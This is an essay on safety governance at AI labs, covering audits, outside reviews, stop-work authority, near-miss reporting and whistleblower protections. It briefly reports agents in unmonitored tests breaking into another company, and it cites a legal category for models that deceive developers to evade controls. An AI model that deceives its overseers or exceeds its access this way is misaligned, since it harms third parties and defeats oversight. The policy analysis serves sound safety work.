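Commercial pressure can weaken a safety argument, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing cut back many safety activities around a new subsystem and told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the new aircraft, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the key differences. Fatal accidents followed, and airlines had to ground the whole fleet for more than a year. An independent team would have had less reason to accept the tanker's record as sufficient evidence. An AI lab makes a similar argument when it relies on tests of an earlier version of a model.

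Internal auditors, unlike testers, check whether everyone else, including the safety team, follows the procedures and whether the procedures work. They work for the company but outside the teams they examine, and in a well-run company they report to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives seven of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, a score of zero for internal audit. Microsoft has the highest score, at 50%. OpenAI scores 90% for its advisory group, but its leaders can make decisions without the group.

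These scores cover only what companies have published, so a company with a zero may still have auditors. The field's youth is a weak excuse for the low scores, because banks and nuclear plants have used internal audit and risk committees for decades and labs could adopt them too. A company that combined the best governance commitments its peers have already made would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

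### What outside reviewers can find out

A company can also pay outsiders to review its safety practices. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would keep the danger acceptably low. A lab can pass a compliance review even if its framework is inadequate.

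Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. The four biggest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets but know little about advanced AI. Organisations such as METR know the models but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. A review costs money, takes up managers' time and gives more people access to sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

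Reviewers can also be too lenient. An auditor wants to keep a large client, and it has more to lose if it also sells that client consulting or model tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives all 12 companies a zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Even an honest reviewer depends on what employees are willing to say. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons employees may hold back. Some fear punishment from managers or colleagues, some think speaking up won't change anything, and others may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Staff whose shares will rise in value after a successful launch have a common interest in staying silent, and research on group rewards suggests that people may be dishonest together when they all gain from it. Company lawyers may also discourage candour, because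 a written finding that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court.

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. A lab can encourage this by letting reviewers interview staff privately and run anonymous surveys, and by telling staff in writing what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say. OpenAI's dispute with the researcher Tomek Korbak over his contacts with METR shows why this written guidance matters. Homewood and colleagues also mention bonuses for compliance, but these could give staff a new reason to hide a breach.

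The clearest example from an AI lab is METR's review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. METR found the survey's flaws because Anthropic let it examine the substance of the decision. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had done an assessment and published the result would have missed them.

Most legal requirements for audits will not go that far. According to METR (2026), an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks only whether the company wrote and followed its framework and published the required reports, and does not have to judge whether its models are safe. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers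 addresses launch pressure more directly. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, about four times as long as OpenAI's testers had with GPT-4o.

An audit can also increase confidence without justifying it. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. Vague promises make this more likely. If a framework says that a company "may" consult outside experts, the company complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such phrases with specific conditions, such as a test score above which the company must consult an expert. Before a review starts, the board could also ask the auditor to name a finding that would lead to a failing verdict, because the review isn't worth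 paying for if the auditor can't name one.

### Letting people stop work

Stop-work authority lets any employee halt work that looks unsafe. It addresses cases where people notice something wrong but carry on because nobody feels entitled to interrupt. It works only if whoever wants to restart the work has to explain why the work is safe.

A lab should judge an engineer's decision to stop a training run by what the engineer knew at the time. Suppose that a one-day stop costs the lab $1 million and that the suspected fault would cause $100 million of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the engineer is right. If engineers stop work whenever the chance is 2%, the lab gains on average, but about 98 of every 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who judges each stop by its result will conclude that these engineers are nearly always wrong, and they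 will soon learn not to stop runs.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms applies part of this idea, but it gives the authority to particular people responding to particular alarms rather than to anyone who is worried. The rule is too new for outsiders to know how it works when a pause would delay an important launch.

Stop-work authority is easy to announce, so it can end up existing in name only. A year without stops might mean that nothing went wrong or that everyone was afraid to stop work. A drill can help distinguish these explanations. Nvidia's safety framework commits the company to regular safety drills, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A lab could stage an alarm during a run that a senior researcher cares about and see whether the junior person on call stops the run.

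### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

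The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA runs it, so the reports don't go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can punish the people who file them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and put reports in a public database.

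Reporting also brings legal protection. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported the event within ten days and has had no recent violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, so the same rule in an AI lab wouldn't protect an engineer who knowingly switched off a monitor.

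Near misses matter most where accidents are rare. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, staff could learn almost nothing from ten years without one. But if there are 50 near misses for every accident, the laboratory should have about five near misses in those ten years, and the chance of having none is below 1%. Hearing about those five would give staff a much better idea of the danger than hearing only that nobody was hurt. The real ratio at an AI lab is unknown, and the calculation fails if near misses and catastrophes have different causes.

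The new AI laws require companies to report incidents, but this is a poor substitute for reporting near misses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that harm has already occurred. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports go to a state agency, and a company that fails to report can face a fine, so company lawyers will probably want to decide what counts as a reportable incident.

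Aviation's reporting system has weaknesses too. Reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean more danger or more honesty. Some pilots file them mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. A lab that set a target for near-miss reports would get trivial ones, and rewarding teams for having none would discourage them from reporting. A lab would do better to track how many reports led to a change, and to tell the person who filed each one what happened as a result.

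### Channels inside the labs

An engineer who sees a manager waive a required review needs a way to report it without going through that manager. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined a framework under which Anthropic let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to members of the board if the complaint was about that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Former OpenAI staff had faced such an agreement until the company dropped the clause.

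Anthropic and G42 each score 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, and Microsoft and xAI score 75%. OpenAI scores 25% because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate. Companies do worse at building attention to risk into everyday work. Eight of the 12 companies score 10% or less, and Nvidia leads with 75%, partly because it interviews engineering teams about early signs of danger.

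xAI's high score for speaking up sits oddly with former employees' accounts of the company, so these ratings are a poor guide to practice.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its board every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects two kinds of report on different terms.

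Any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities, or to a colleague with the power to correct it. A company's failure to follow its own published framework counts as a violation, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for it. An engineer who sees the company skip a review that the framework requires can therefore report it without showing that a disaster was likely.

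If the company has broken no rule, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests might have had to meet that standard, because the company's rules did not then require monitoring. A vague framework therefore weakens the position of whistleblowers as well as auditors.

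California's AI safety law also does not cover outside evaluators or contractors, who do much of the testing for dangerous abilities. Nor does it protect employees who report concerns to those evaluators. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is little to a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages and the law makes retaliation easier to prove. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

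New York's AI safety law takes effect in January 2027 but contains no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. The Illinois law begins to take effect the same day and goes further than California's in one respect. It bars retaliation for good-faith reports of violations without specifying who must receive them, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press. In Europe, employees whose contracts fall under EU law are protected from retaliation and can report to the EU's AI Office online.

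Compliance with these laws can become token too. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes a duty to give employees written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it. A company can collect every signature without anyone learning whom to call. To check what staff know, it could use a short anonymous survey on where they would take a concern and whether they think raising it would harm their careers.

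### Building buy-in

All of these measures work better if people want them to. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations have looked for workplaces where that seems to be the case. These organisations do complex and dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and the usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, whose crews include many teenagers with a few months of training. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five principles that such organisations follow:

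- They are preoccupied with failure, and treat a close call as a sign that something is wrong rather than as proof that the safeguards worked.
- They are reluctant to simplify. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had treated damage from falling foam as a familiar maintenance problem, which made it easier to dismiss.
- They are sensitive to operations, so their leaders know what is happening now as well as what the plan says.
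- They are committed to resilience, and keep spare people and resources so they can recover when something unexpected happens.
- They defer to expertise, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff treated the agents' behaviour as a software fault, which was an oversimplification. Leaders who paid close attention to day-to-day operations would have known which tests were running unmonitored.

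But the research can't show that adopting the principles makes an organisation reliable. Researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents and then described what they had in common. Less reliable organisations may have followed some of the same principles. Spare staff and computing power are also expensive, and a lab under pressure from rivals will be tempted to use them for research.

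David Robinson made the comparison with nuclear power when he resigned from OpenAI. In both fields, a single failure could harm many people outside the organisation. But a nuclear plant runs the same equipment for decades, and its operators mostly try to keep it within known limits, while an AI lab tries to build something with abilities that no earlier system had. Chip designers and makers of self-driving cars may be better models for that part of the work, because they also have to look for unknown faults in a new product. Plant operators also work beside the reactor, whereas an AI engineer may never meet anyone harmed by a model.

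### Agreement about the risk

Critics object that a safety culture needs people to agree about the danger. Everyone in an operating theatre recognizes a patient's death as a harm, but AI researchers disagree about whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Safety experts disagree too. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls for labs to learn from past disasters but dismisses concern about hypothetical future AI systems, which are the main subject of the labs' frameworks, as a distraction from present harms.

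This is a serious obstacle to the buy-in Arnold described, in which everyone is convinced of the same large risk. But a lab may not need that much agreement. Engineers who disagree about human extinction can still agree that an agent should not break into another company, and that someone should find out why it did. Near-miss reports and planted faults give them specific events to discuss. This agreement would support monitoring and access rules, but would help less when a lab has to decide whether to pause because of a danger nobody has yet seen.

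A second objection is that managers can't simply impose a culture. They can hold workshops and publish values, but employees learn more from what happens to the first person who delays a launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. If a lab praises these people but promotes their colleagues instead, employees will conclude that it doesn't really value criticism. Culture also changes slowly. One group of hospitals in Iowa that reported far fewer serious errors attributed this to about eight years of work on management and culture, and a lab may release dozens of models in that time.

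### Whether only regulation produces such cultures

The reader of Arnold's post who thought only regulators could create a culture of responsibility pointed to banking and biomedical research, which are heavily regulated and have highly developed risk management. Fines and public embarrassment give executives a reason to listen to their safety staff.

The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that regulation is enough or that it always comes first. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, partly because an accident at any plant threatened all of them. A federal regulator already oversaw them, so the example supports both the case for regulation and the case for industry acting on its own. AI labs also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against them,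 though so far they have mostly competed.

Regulation also produces some of the clutter that undermines buy-in. Raheemy and colleagues cite research on laws that let companies design their own safety systems and have regulators check that the systems exist. Companies respond by producing documents that are easy to audit, whether or not they reduce the danger, much as Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the surgical checklist. California and Illinois take a similar approach by requiring labs to write safety frameworks and penalising them for departing from what they wrote.

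The EU's code is meant to regulate culture more directly. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk and to keeping risk managers independent. A regulator can check whether a company has a channel for such challenges, but will find it harder to tell whether staff feel safe using it.

Labs could test directly whether buy-in changes what engineers do, a claim that so far rests on analogy. A lab with 40 engineering teams could choose 20 at random, have them redesign their own safety checks with the people who review them, and leave the other 20 teams' checks unchanged. It could then plant the same faults in the work of all 40 teams and compare how many faults each group reported, how quickly, and whether anyone stopped work. The trial would not show whether the lab had become less likely to cause a catastrophe.
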